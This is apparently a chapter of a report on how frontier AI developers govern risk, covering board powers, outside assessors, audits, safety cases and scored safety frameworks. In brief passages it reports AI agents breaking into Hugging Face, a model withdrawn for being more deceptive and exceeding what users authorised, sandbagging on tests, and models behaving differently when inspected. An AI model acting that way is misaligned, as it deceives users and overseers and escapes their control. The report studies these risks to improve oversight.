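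A more serious gap comes from the phrase "operating as intended", which defines the task of both the internal team and the outside auditor. Larch's data limit could operate as intended and still be far too high. An auditor who kept to the defined task would not ask whether the limit was strict enough or whether Larch should release the model. In a bank, the second line and the board's risk committee are responsible for those questions.

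The National Law Review notes that the accord also does not define the auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, or what they must report or publish. The companies choose and pay their own auditors. The accord does not specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirement, names no supervising agency and sets no penalties.

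The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes this flexibility, and points out that the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company for breaking a public promise, which would give the accord some force. But Cato also asks who would decide whether a company's controls were "robust", whether a favourable audit would protect it from prosecution, and what would happen to a new developer that had never signed. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so for now the companies being audited are also writing the standards they will be audited against.

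### OpenAI

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses new models and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether a model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The group therefore belongs to the second line and cannot block a release. Under the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in 2023, the company's leaders also appointed the group's members, for one year at a time.

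The Safety and Security Committee has more power. It sits within the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. A 2025 agreement with California's attorney general allows the committee to halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, but many of the foundation's other directors also sit on the company's. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law quoted by Stokel-Walker, worries that the prospect of profits may dazzle them.

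A legal power can also be very hard to use. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about safety, but a committee that halted a profitable release would face pressure from the same employees and investors.

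The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) regards the July breach of Hugging Face as the biggest test yet of the non-profit's oversight. OpenAI could help outsiders judge how well that oversight worked by publishing the date when the committee first heard about the May and June warnings.

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) describe their tasks, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) sets out many of the limits.

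| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Covers agreed models, periods and questions; OpenAI selects the staff it can interview |
| METR | Dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed, and whether OpenAI's monitoring can recognise it | Narrower than METR's own proposal; scope of the second part still under discussion |
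| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's safety tests after training and, in 2027, how the results affect releases | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms show how such limits work. Six of its researchers will spend four months inside OpenAI and publish two reports. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An engineer's warning could therefore go unpublished here too, although Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

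Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that an investigation on these terms is not independent. OpenAI replies, in effect, that assessors will see source code, training data and unreleased versions of models. The blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. thezvi's view seems the fairest. Some secrecy is normal, and financial auditors also keep their clients' secrets. But a British company's auditor has a legal right to see its books at any time and demand explanations from its staff, and an employee who knowingly misleads the auditor commits a crime.

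The four assessors also do different kinds of work. Goodfire will help debug OpenAI's models, which may be valuable, but it makes Goodfire more like a consultant than an auditor. American law forbids auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, because they might end up judging their own advice.

None of the four assessors can stop a release, and OpenAI can choose different ones next time. According to a summary by the marketing firm Stan Ventures, OpenAI's stated policy is to compensate assessors with funding or subsidised computing that never depends on the result. An assessor could still hope that a mild report will bring more work. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve the post reporting the results before it was published.

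### Anthropic

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Under its prospectus, the seven founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many shares other investors buy. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and removes a majority of the directors. The trust's single share brings no profits, an arrangement Anthropic says is meant to keep the trustees from having any financial interest in the company. But the founders helped select the first trustees.

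The trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust exercises its power through the directors. It would have to find directors willing to remove him, or replace those who refused.

Accounts differ on whether the trust could do this alone. Stokel-Walker reports that it can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. But HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a partly automated rewrite of other news reports, says the trust can freely choose only three. It nominates a fourth, who may hold the deciding vote, but a board committee must agree to that director's appointment or removal. The founders are likely to control this committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder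 to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. She is a founder and the chief executive's sister.

If that version is right, the trust is one vote short of a majority whenever the founders object. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi also describes one of the seats as less straightforward, and concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. The trustees have a great deal of influence, but investors and the public should not assume they have the final say.

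It is less clear who can refuse to release a dangerous model. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker he had seen no explicit rule that such decisions must go to the board. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left them to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, both members of staff.

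### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework assigned internal councils, including its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council, to review plans for dangerous capabilities. The councils can bring in people from outside a project, but their members work for Google, so the councils are part of management. The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, has an audit committee. Alphabet's two founders held just over half of the shareholder votes in 2025, so other investors could not replace the directors without the support of at least one founder.

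Meta's 2025 framework left release decisions to senior leaders after an internal review. Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chairman, and he controls most of the votes, so nobody can dismiss him. Meta's Oversight Board rules on posts on its social networks and has no power over its AI models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommended that Meta set up auditing for its safety framework and strengthen its whistleblower protections. Whistleblower protections matter more at a company controlled by one person, because an employee who cannot persuade Zuckerberg has no higher authority inside Meta to turn to.

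### Audits required by law

Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits of frontier developers. California's SB 1047 would have required yearly third-party audits, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024, and the law that the state passed the next year relies on publication instead. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to using independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models. They may skip this if a model is no more dangerous than one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

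An audit duty is only as demanding as the standard the auditor applies. If the auditor only has to check whether a company followed its own policy, a company with a weak policy will pass easily. The rules on the auditor's independence matter as well. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms pay for a yearly audit, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The same auditor may serve for no more than ten years in a row and may not sell the platform related services in the year before or after the audit.

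There is unusually good evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and three colleagues, reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

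A government could do something similar for AI by charging developers a levy and assigning the auditors itself. However, the experiment changed several things at once, and the repeat measurements may have caused much of the effect. A second inspector can check a chimney reading by measuring again, but two competent auditors of a frontier model may honestly disagree, so a regulator would find it much harder to detect an auditor who had been too lenient.

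## Does formal risk management reduce harm?

Researchers in Gujarat could tell that better auditing worked because they could measure chimney emissions. Hardly anyone has tested risk registers, risk committees or statements of risk appetite in this way. Some scholars think these practices spread mostly for reasons other than preventing harm.

### The sceptics

In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued that hospitals, universities and charities had begun to manage risk in the same formal way from the mid-1990s because they were under pressure to show that they were in control. He also argued that their staff increasingly managed the risk of being blamed. A doctor who fears a complaint, for example, may fill a letter with warnings instead of giving a clear opinion.

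Power's *Organized Uncertainty* (2007) describes how risk management became something that outsiders could inspect. An auditor can easily check that a risk register exists and that somebody updated it last month, but checking that it lists the right dangers is much harder, so organisations put their effort into the paperwork. Larch's head of security might add 40 minor risks to the register before a release so that she can point to an entry whatever goes wrong, which would leave her less time to protect the model weights from theft.

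This explains why risk management spread, but not whether it works. Seat belts save lives even if a carmaker fits them only because it fears lawsuits.

In *The Failure of Risk Management* (2009), the consultant Douglas Hubbard asked how an organisation would know if its risk management method did not work. Cox had found mathematical faults in risk matrices, but Hubbard criticised most popular methods because their users rarely test them and judge them by whether managers feel better informed. He compared this to a placebo. In an experiment in the early 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic asked eight experienced horse-racing handicappers to predict races using 5 facts about the horses, then 10, 20 and 40. Their accuracy hardly changed, but their confidence nearly doubled. Scoring 40 risks in a workshop could likewise make a board more confident without making its judgements more accurate.

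Hubbard also pointed out that a bad risk management method is a common-cause failure, because the organisation uses it for every other risk. He recommends using probabilities and simulations, and training people to give realistic ranges. There is good evidence that this training improves people's ranges, but little evidence that companies that adopt all his recommendations have fewer disasters. He sells this kind of training, so his question applies to his own methods too.

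*From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (2011) examines the daily work of risk officers. Anette Mikes, who later worked with Robert Kaplan on the three classes of risk, studied two banks in detail and carried out 53 interviews with risk staff at five others. Risk officers at some banks tried to measure every risk and combine the results into one figure, while those at others distrusted such figures for large decisions and brought senior managers scenarios and their own opinions about new dangers.

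Two banks with the same organisation chart could therefore have very different risk functions. Officers who mainly measured risk could produce excellent reports without changing any decisions. Those who influenced decisions were less independent, because they were partly judging their own advice. The three lines model has the same problem. Mikes did not measure which banks lost less money, so her work shows why two companies might get different results from the same system, but not which approach is safer.

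### Insurers and banks

The best-known study of enterprise risk management (ERM) is *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management* by Robert Hoyt and Andre Liebenberg (2011). They searched the reports and news coverage of 117 listed American insurers from 1998 to 2005 for signs of an ERM programme, such as the appointment of a chief risk officer. After allowing for differences such as size, they found that insurers with ERM had market values about 20 percent higher than those without it.

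An effect this large is hard to believe. Hoyt and Liebenberg's measure of value included an insurer's debts to its policyholders and others. If an insurer has assets of $10 billion and debts of $8 billion, a 20 percent rise in that measure would double its shareholders' stake, from $2 billion to $4 billion. A more likely explanation is that well-run insurers also tended to adopt ERM. Hoyt and Liebenberg used a statistical model to correct for this, but no such model can account for everything that makes a company well run.

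Later results were mixed. Michael McShane and colleagues (2011) used a rating agency's scores for 82 insurers, which measured how good each programme was, not just whether it existed. The insurers' value rose with the quality of traditional risk management but did not rise further when a company moved up to full ERM. Donald Pagach and Richard Warr (2010) followed 106 companies that had hired a chief risk officer and found steadier earnings but little other change.

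All three studies also measured outcomes for shareholders, not harm to people outside the company. A release that is worthwhile for Larch's shareholders can still do much greater expected harm to other people, so a higher share price is weak evidence of safety.

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli came closer to measuring harm in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013). They scored the risk functions of more than 70 large American banking groups between 1995 and 2010. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people and earned a salary close to the chief executive's, and if its board's risk committee was experienced and met often. They measured tail risk as the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5 percent of trading days each year. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans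 during it.

A bank may appoint a powerful risk officer because it is already cautious, in which case its caution could explain the result without the officer having any effect. Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of constant differences in caution between banks. But a bank that becomes more cautious, perhaps under a new chief executive, may strengthen its risk function and reduce its lending at the same time. Their result still fits what happened at HBOS, where the risk directors had little standing. However, it concerns the risk officer's authority, so it is not evidence that risk registers or rating scales work.

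### Surgical checklists

Hospitals provide a better test because they count deaths. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which staff go through aloud in three stages: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm the patient's name and the part of the body to be operated on, check that someone has given antibiotics, introduce themselves and count the sponges.

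Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Ontario later told its hospitals to use a checklist, and David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared results at 101 of them in the three months before and the three months after each hospital started using one. In Norway, Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) had surgical departments at two hospitals start using the checklist at different times, in random order, to separate its effect from other changes over time.

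| Study | Operations before and after | Deaths | Patients with complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | 3,733 and 3,955 | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Ontario | 109,341 and 106,370 | 0.71% to 0.65% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Norway | 2,212 and 2,263 | 1.6% to 1.0% | 19.9% to 11.5% |

The fall in deaths in the first row is very unlikely to be chance, but the study had no comparison group, so something else may have improved at the same time. The fall is also suspiciously large, because deaths nearly halved while the share of patients who received all six safety measures that the researchers tracked rose only from 34 to 57 percent.

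In Ontario, neither change was statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise, so they allow for a modest benefit but not a halving. In Norway, chance could also explain the fall in deaths, but not the fall in complications.

One explanation for the difference is that Ontario's hospitals were safer to begin with. In the 2009 study, most of the reduction in deaths came from hospitals in poorer countries. Another explanation is that staff in the eight hospitals had volunteered and received training, whereas staff in Ontario were following an order. Ontario's hospitals reported that they used the checklist almost every time, but such reports can be badly wrong. Shauna Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations at an American children's hospital that reported 100 percent compliance. On average, the staff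 carried out about 4 of the 13 checks.

This supports part of Power's argument, since people ordered to use a checklist can tick the boxes without doing the checks. But the Norwegian result also counts against Hubbard's suspicion that formal methods are placebos, because surgeons' confidence alone doesn't reduce patients' complications. A formal procedure can reduce harm when it changes what people do during surgery.

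### What is a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Unlike a risk register or checklist, it can't be completed without explaining why the activity is safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, add that it must be defensible, so the people who write it have to be able to answer critics.

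A safety case has a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Larch might write this one for its staged release:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | For six months, 500 approved companies can use the model without anyone getting serious help to make a biological weapon |
| Argument | To get such help, a customer would have to get round the model's refusals and then escape the software that monitors conversations, and both are unlikely |
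| Evidence | Hired experts made 300 attempts to get a dangerous answer, and all failed; the monitor caught 96 of 100 planted conversations |
| Conditions | Customers use the version that the experts tested, and nobody publishes a new way round the refusals |

Writing the argument out makes it easier to criticise. By the rule of three, 300 failed attempts show only that fewer than about 1 attempt in 100 succeeds. If customers made 1,000 attempts, up to 10 might succeed. The monitor misses 4 percent, so on average at most 0.4 of those would go unnoticed, but only if the monitor and the refusals fail independently. A disguise that gets past the model may well get past the monitor too, so Larch should test for this before relying on the 0.4 estimate.

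The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking of this kind. His example is a fault that is too rare to show up in tests but appears once many people use the model.

### Piper Alpha

Safety cases became well known because of an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea that killed 167 people. On 6 July 1988, workers removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. When the other pump stopped that night, the night shift started the one under maintenance. They did not know the valve was missing, because its permit was separate from the pump's. Gas leaked out and exploded.

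The platform's owner had a formal permit system to prevent this, but staff often did not follow it as written. In 1990 Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended requiring every operator to present a safety case to the regulator, and regulations made this law in 1992. British nuclear and chemical plants already had similar duties. The aim was to make companies work out how their own platform could kill people, rather than just follow a list of official rules.

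No platform accident in British waters has been as deadly since Piper Alpha in 1988, but such accidents are rare. British offshore gas production began in 1967, so there was one disaster on this scale in the first 21 years. If the rate had stayed the same, there would still be about a 16 percent chance of none in the next 38 years. The government also moved responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator and required valves that cut off the gas pipelines in an emergency, so any improvement cannot be attributed to safety cases alone.

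### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct, in a part of the aircraft whose design had been dangerous for decades.

The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have found the danger. The people who wrote the safety case assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the work as paperwork. When BAE Systems handed the case over, about 40 percent of the hazards were still open and another 30 percent were unclassified, but its staff gave the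 impression that they had finished.

The independent adviser, QinetiQ, also supported the safety case without properly reading the reports, according to Haddon-Cave. In 2004 a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod, which should have made everyone look at the case again. Each safe return had made the danger easier to overlook, as in Vaughan's account of the shuttle.

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would look for danger instead of reassurance. He also wanted them to be short and written by people who know the system. Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STAMP, similarly argued in 2011 that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that they should try to show that it is unsafe instead. She also found little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents.

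### Proposals for AI

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) said in August 2024 that it planned to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed, focusing on loss of human control. Two months later, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use safety cases in their own decisions and governments use them in regulation.

OpenAI made a more immediate proposal on 28 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new abilities emerge as models improve. The Indian Express'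 *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the guidelines do not cover the use of models inside or outside the company.

The documents would have to explain how the training avoids rewarding bad behaviour, how the company contains the model and how it monitors what the model does. Bu Shuqing, a writer for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"):

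- Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to respond.
- The head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
- The senior leader in charge of the run is responsible for the safety case, and this counts in performance reviews.
- Internal oversight bodies can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
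- If a new problem might invalidate the case, staff start a plan to pause all the affected training.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release.

### What would stop another Nimrod?

Nobody writing the Nimrod safety case seriously considered that the aircraft might be unsafe. OpenAI, by contrast, has shown that it can stop work for lack of evidence. In August it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence about the model's behaviour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond what users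 had authorised. But it made both decisions before it had fully put the new guidelines into practice, so neither decision tests them.

Two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor security months before the breach of Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. The security researcher Sean Heelan, quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks OpenAI assumes that its training must happen and then tries to limit the incidents. He would allow training only with a guarantee that it will not interfere with other organisations. If Heelan is right, a safety case written by OpenAI could easily become an explanation of a decision already made.

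The dissent report is the best protection in the proposal because it gives somebody the job of finding faults, as Leveson recommended. It works only if that person feels free to be harsh. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped to lead its safety case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Even if OpenAI is, staff who are unsure why the researchers were dismissed may write milder reports.

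Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. Outsiders with the time and access to read the evidence would help, though the Nimrod case shows that an outside adviser who doesn't read it is not enough. OpenAI says its four new assessors complement its safety cases, and Transluce will see some of the documents. However, thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. At the children's hospital, an auditor who read only the records would not have known that staff were skipping most of the checks.

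The person who approves a safety case may also not understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that a language model can now write a case that sounds coherent even if nobody at the company understands it. They propose that each decision-maker sign a short statement of what she does and doesn't understand, and show that she can explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. Larch's chief executive, for example, might have to predict what would happen if the monitor failed for a day.

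Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary robotics company and on a published argument that advanced AI would kill everyone. They also designed tests for decision-makers, which would have been difficult for anyone who approved the Nimrod case without reading it. They have not yet given the tests to anyone, so it is unclear whether a busy executive could pass, or would agree to try.

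A safety case also has to change when something goes wrong. OpenAI's plan to pause affected runs would address the problem of the burst duct in 2004, provided staff recognise a warning. The blogger thezvi would count any attempt by a model to do something forbidden as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. This is sensible because a blocked attempt can reveal a fault in the safety case before it causes harm. He also doubts that following the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

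David Robinson, who helped to draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, thinks rules matter less than culture. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports his view that the company moves too fast from one launch to the next, and that frontier developers should plan as slowly and carefully as nuclear plants do. The evidence from Piper Alpha and the operating theatres supports this view, since the staff there had good rules and often did not follow them. But culture is even harder to inspect than a safety case. Any company can claim to have a good culture, so a veto that somebody has used is better evidence.

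Reviewers also need to know what would count as failure. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's proposal that all leading developers should have to show that their safeguards are adequate before their models exceed agreed limits. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't specify where the limit should be or how a developer would pass the check. By contrast, Larch's directors can reject a safety case for the security of its weights because, before anyone wrote the case, they set a limit of 1 percent a year.

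## How far do frontier AI developers follow established practice?

In 2023, the largest AI developers were only starting to write policies on severe risks, and researchers looked for methods these companies could borrow. Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett reviewed ten techniques from other dangerous industries, including Delphi studies, STPA, checklists and risk matrices. They wrote that professionals in other industries would find these techniques obvious. They also wrote that the techniques would not be enough for catastrophic risks from AI, but that companies should still take the simple step of considering them.

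One of the ten was the fishbone diagram, which shows a possible disaster as the head of a fish and its causes as the bones. It suits people who can imagine an outcome but don't know what would lead to it. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Koessler and Schuett warned that it works badly when causes reinforce one another, as when two companies each hurry because the other does.

In 2025, Siméon Campos and colleagues proposed a whole risk management system rather than a single technique. As Stelling and colleagues summarise it, the system consists of finding risks, analysing them against a stated limit, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. Two measurements connect these parts. A *key risk indicator* is a proxy for the level of danger, and a *key control indicator* measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach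 a threshold too.

Here is how Larch might apply this to one risk:

| Part | Larch's entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Criminals use the model in a cyberattack that does over $1 billion of damage |
| Risk tolerance | The model may add at most 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of such an attack |
| Risk indicator | Share of 40 hard hacking tasks that the model completes by itself; threshold 50 percent |
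| Controls | Refusals, monitoring of conversations, and identity checks |
| Control indicator | Share of skilled attackers who still get useful help after a week of trying; must be below 1 in 10 |
| If the controls fall short | Pause development or release until they are good enough |

The two thresholds need a justification. Suppose analysts estimate that a model above the 50 percent threshold would, without safeguards, add 5 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack. To cut that increase to 0.5 points, the safeguards would have to remove 90 percent of the added risk, which is roughly what stopping nine attackers in ten would do. If 30 hired testers each try for a week and all fail, the rule of three supports the claim that the safeguards would stop that many.

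Larch would underestimate its risk if it measured the share of attempts that fail instead of the share of attackers who fail. If safeguards stop 97 percent of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts still has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

### What the developers' documents promise

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues scored the published frameworks of 12 developers against the Campos system. They turned the system into 65 criteria across its four parts, each worth a quarter of the total score. A framework got 0 percent on a criterion it did not mention, 50 percent for a decent treatment with important gaps, and 100 percent for an exemplary one. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One researcher scored three of the parts and another scored governance, then two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

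| Developer | Finding risks | Analysis | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
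| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row shows a hypothetical company that copied the best existing commitment on each criterion. It would score three times the median.

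All 12 developers scored below 25 percent on setting a risk tolerance that outsiders could verify. Meta did best with 22 percent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13. Some had described the harm they wanted to prevent. OpenAI specified thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and xAI specified more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage. But none combined the severity of the harm with a probability it would accept. American aviation rules specify both, allowing a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely at most once in a billion flight-hours.

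Two other gaps were nearly as wide. Nine developers scored zero on looking for unidentified kinds of risk, and the other three scored no more than 10 percent. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6 percent, because most frameworks described research the company hoped to do.

These scores rate what companies wrote, so a high score does not prove good conduct. Amazon scored 74 percent for its security measures, partly because it gave almost three pages of detail and named its encryption standards. A company with equally good security and a shorter document would have scored lower. Scores can also overstate how well a company manages risk, because companies do not always do what they write. xAI had promised to share its test results but released Grok 4 without the usual report. OpenAI scored 90 percent both for its Safety Advisory Group and for its board committee, but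 seven months later its staff failed to escalate the warnings that preceded the breach of Hugging Face.

The choice of evidence also changes the ranking. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks and put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch looked at wider evidence and gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, which had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. One of them, Campos, co-wrote both the scoring paper and the system it applies. The team disclosed the work for G42 and published its reasons for every score, so readers can check them. The scores predate the third version of Anthropic's policy.

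The table can fairly be read as showing how little outsiders could hold each company to at the end of 2025, but it cannot show which company was safest.

### Missing methods and missing effort

The gap between the median and the best existing practice was widest in governance, at 55 percentage points, and narrowest in analysis, at 22. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because developers had more established practice to copy in governance. Banks and airlines have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so an AI developer without them has chosen not to copy a known practice. In analysis, nobody yet has a good method for estimating how likely a frontier model is to cause a disaster.

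Ziosi and colleagues reach a similar view from the other direction. In 2025 an Oxford-led group that included Ziosi had compared AI developers' practice with mature standards in other sectors and found gaps in the standards and guidance. Their 2026 paper on open problems sorts the difficulties by cause. In some cases scientists disagree, in others companies apply a known practice badly, and in the rest frontier AI challenges the established frameworks themselves. At least 11 problems are of this last kind, and they affect every early step of the ISO process:

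- **Scope.** An organisation should define where its system ends. Customers retrain a frontier model, connect it to their own tools and sell the result, so the boundary is unclear.
- **Objectives.** Planners set their aims early and revise them later. A model may turn out to have abilities nobody planned for, and it is hard to say when a company knows enough to fix its aims.
- **Criteria.** Capability thresholds are only loosely connected to actual harm. Methods for choosing between options, such as cost-benefit analysis, cope poorly with public harms that nobody can price.
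- **Identification.** Techniques that examine a system piece by piece miss harm that comes from interactions. Incident databases don't fill the gap, because they contain the events that attracted attention, which may not be the likeliest or the worst.
- **Analysis.** Four problems fall here. A test shows what a model can do, which is not a measure of risk. Companies lack a systematic way to learn what happens after release, to combine those findings with test results, and to present the answer without false precision.

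Test results are less reliable than an engineer would expect. Testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than a later user will have, and small changes in the wording of a task can change the score.

However, some of the problems on their list can be addressed without new science. For example, a developer could start recording the foreseeable misuses of its models now, even if the record would never be complete.

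### How different is AI?

Developers can point to five real differences between their work and that of older industries. Each has a partial precedent.

| Difference | Nearest precedent | What the precedent offers |
|---|---|---|
| No fixed use | Industrial chemicals, which buyers put to thousands of uses | Lists of foreseeable misuse, and limits on who may buy |
| Few base rates | The first nuclear plants | Records of small failures and near misses |
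| Fast change | Security software, which needs constant updates | A fresh check after every important change |
| Adversaries | Banks and airports | Hired testers who behave like thieves |
| Systems that act by themselves | Bank traders, who can hide their losses | Records that the trader cannot alter |

The first four make the work harder and the estimates rougher, but they don't explain why a company would have no internal auditor or no named owner for a risk. A developer with poor estimates arguably has a greater need than an airline for someone to challenge those estimates.

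The fifth and deepest difference is that an AI model may change its behaviour when it is inspected. Most established methods assume that the thing under inspection will not react, which is true of a nuclear reactor. Some remedies still carry over well. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after letting one trader keep the records of his own trades, and the remedy was to separate the two jobs. Similarly, an AI agent should not control the software that monitors it. But an agent, unlike a trader, can work as hundreds of copies at once. Researchers also worry about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test and so hides a dangerous ability.

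### Should the rules come early and imperfect?

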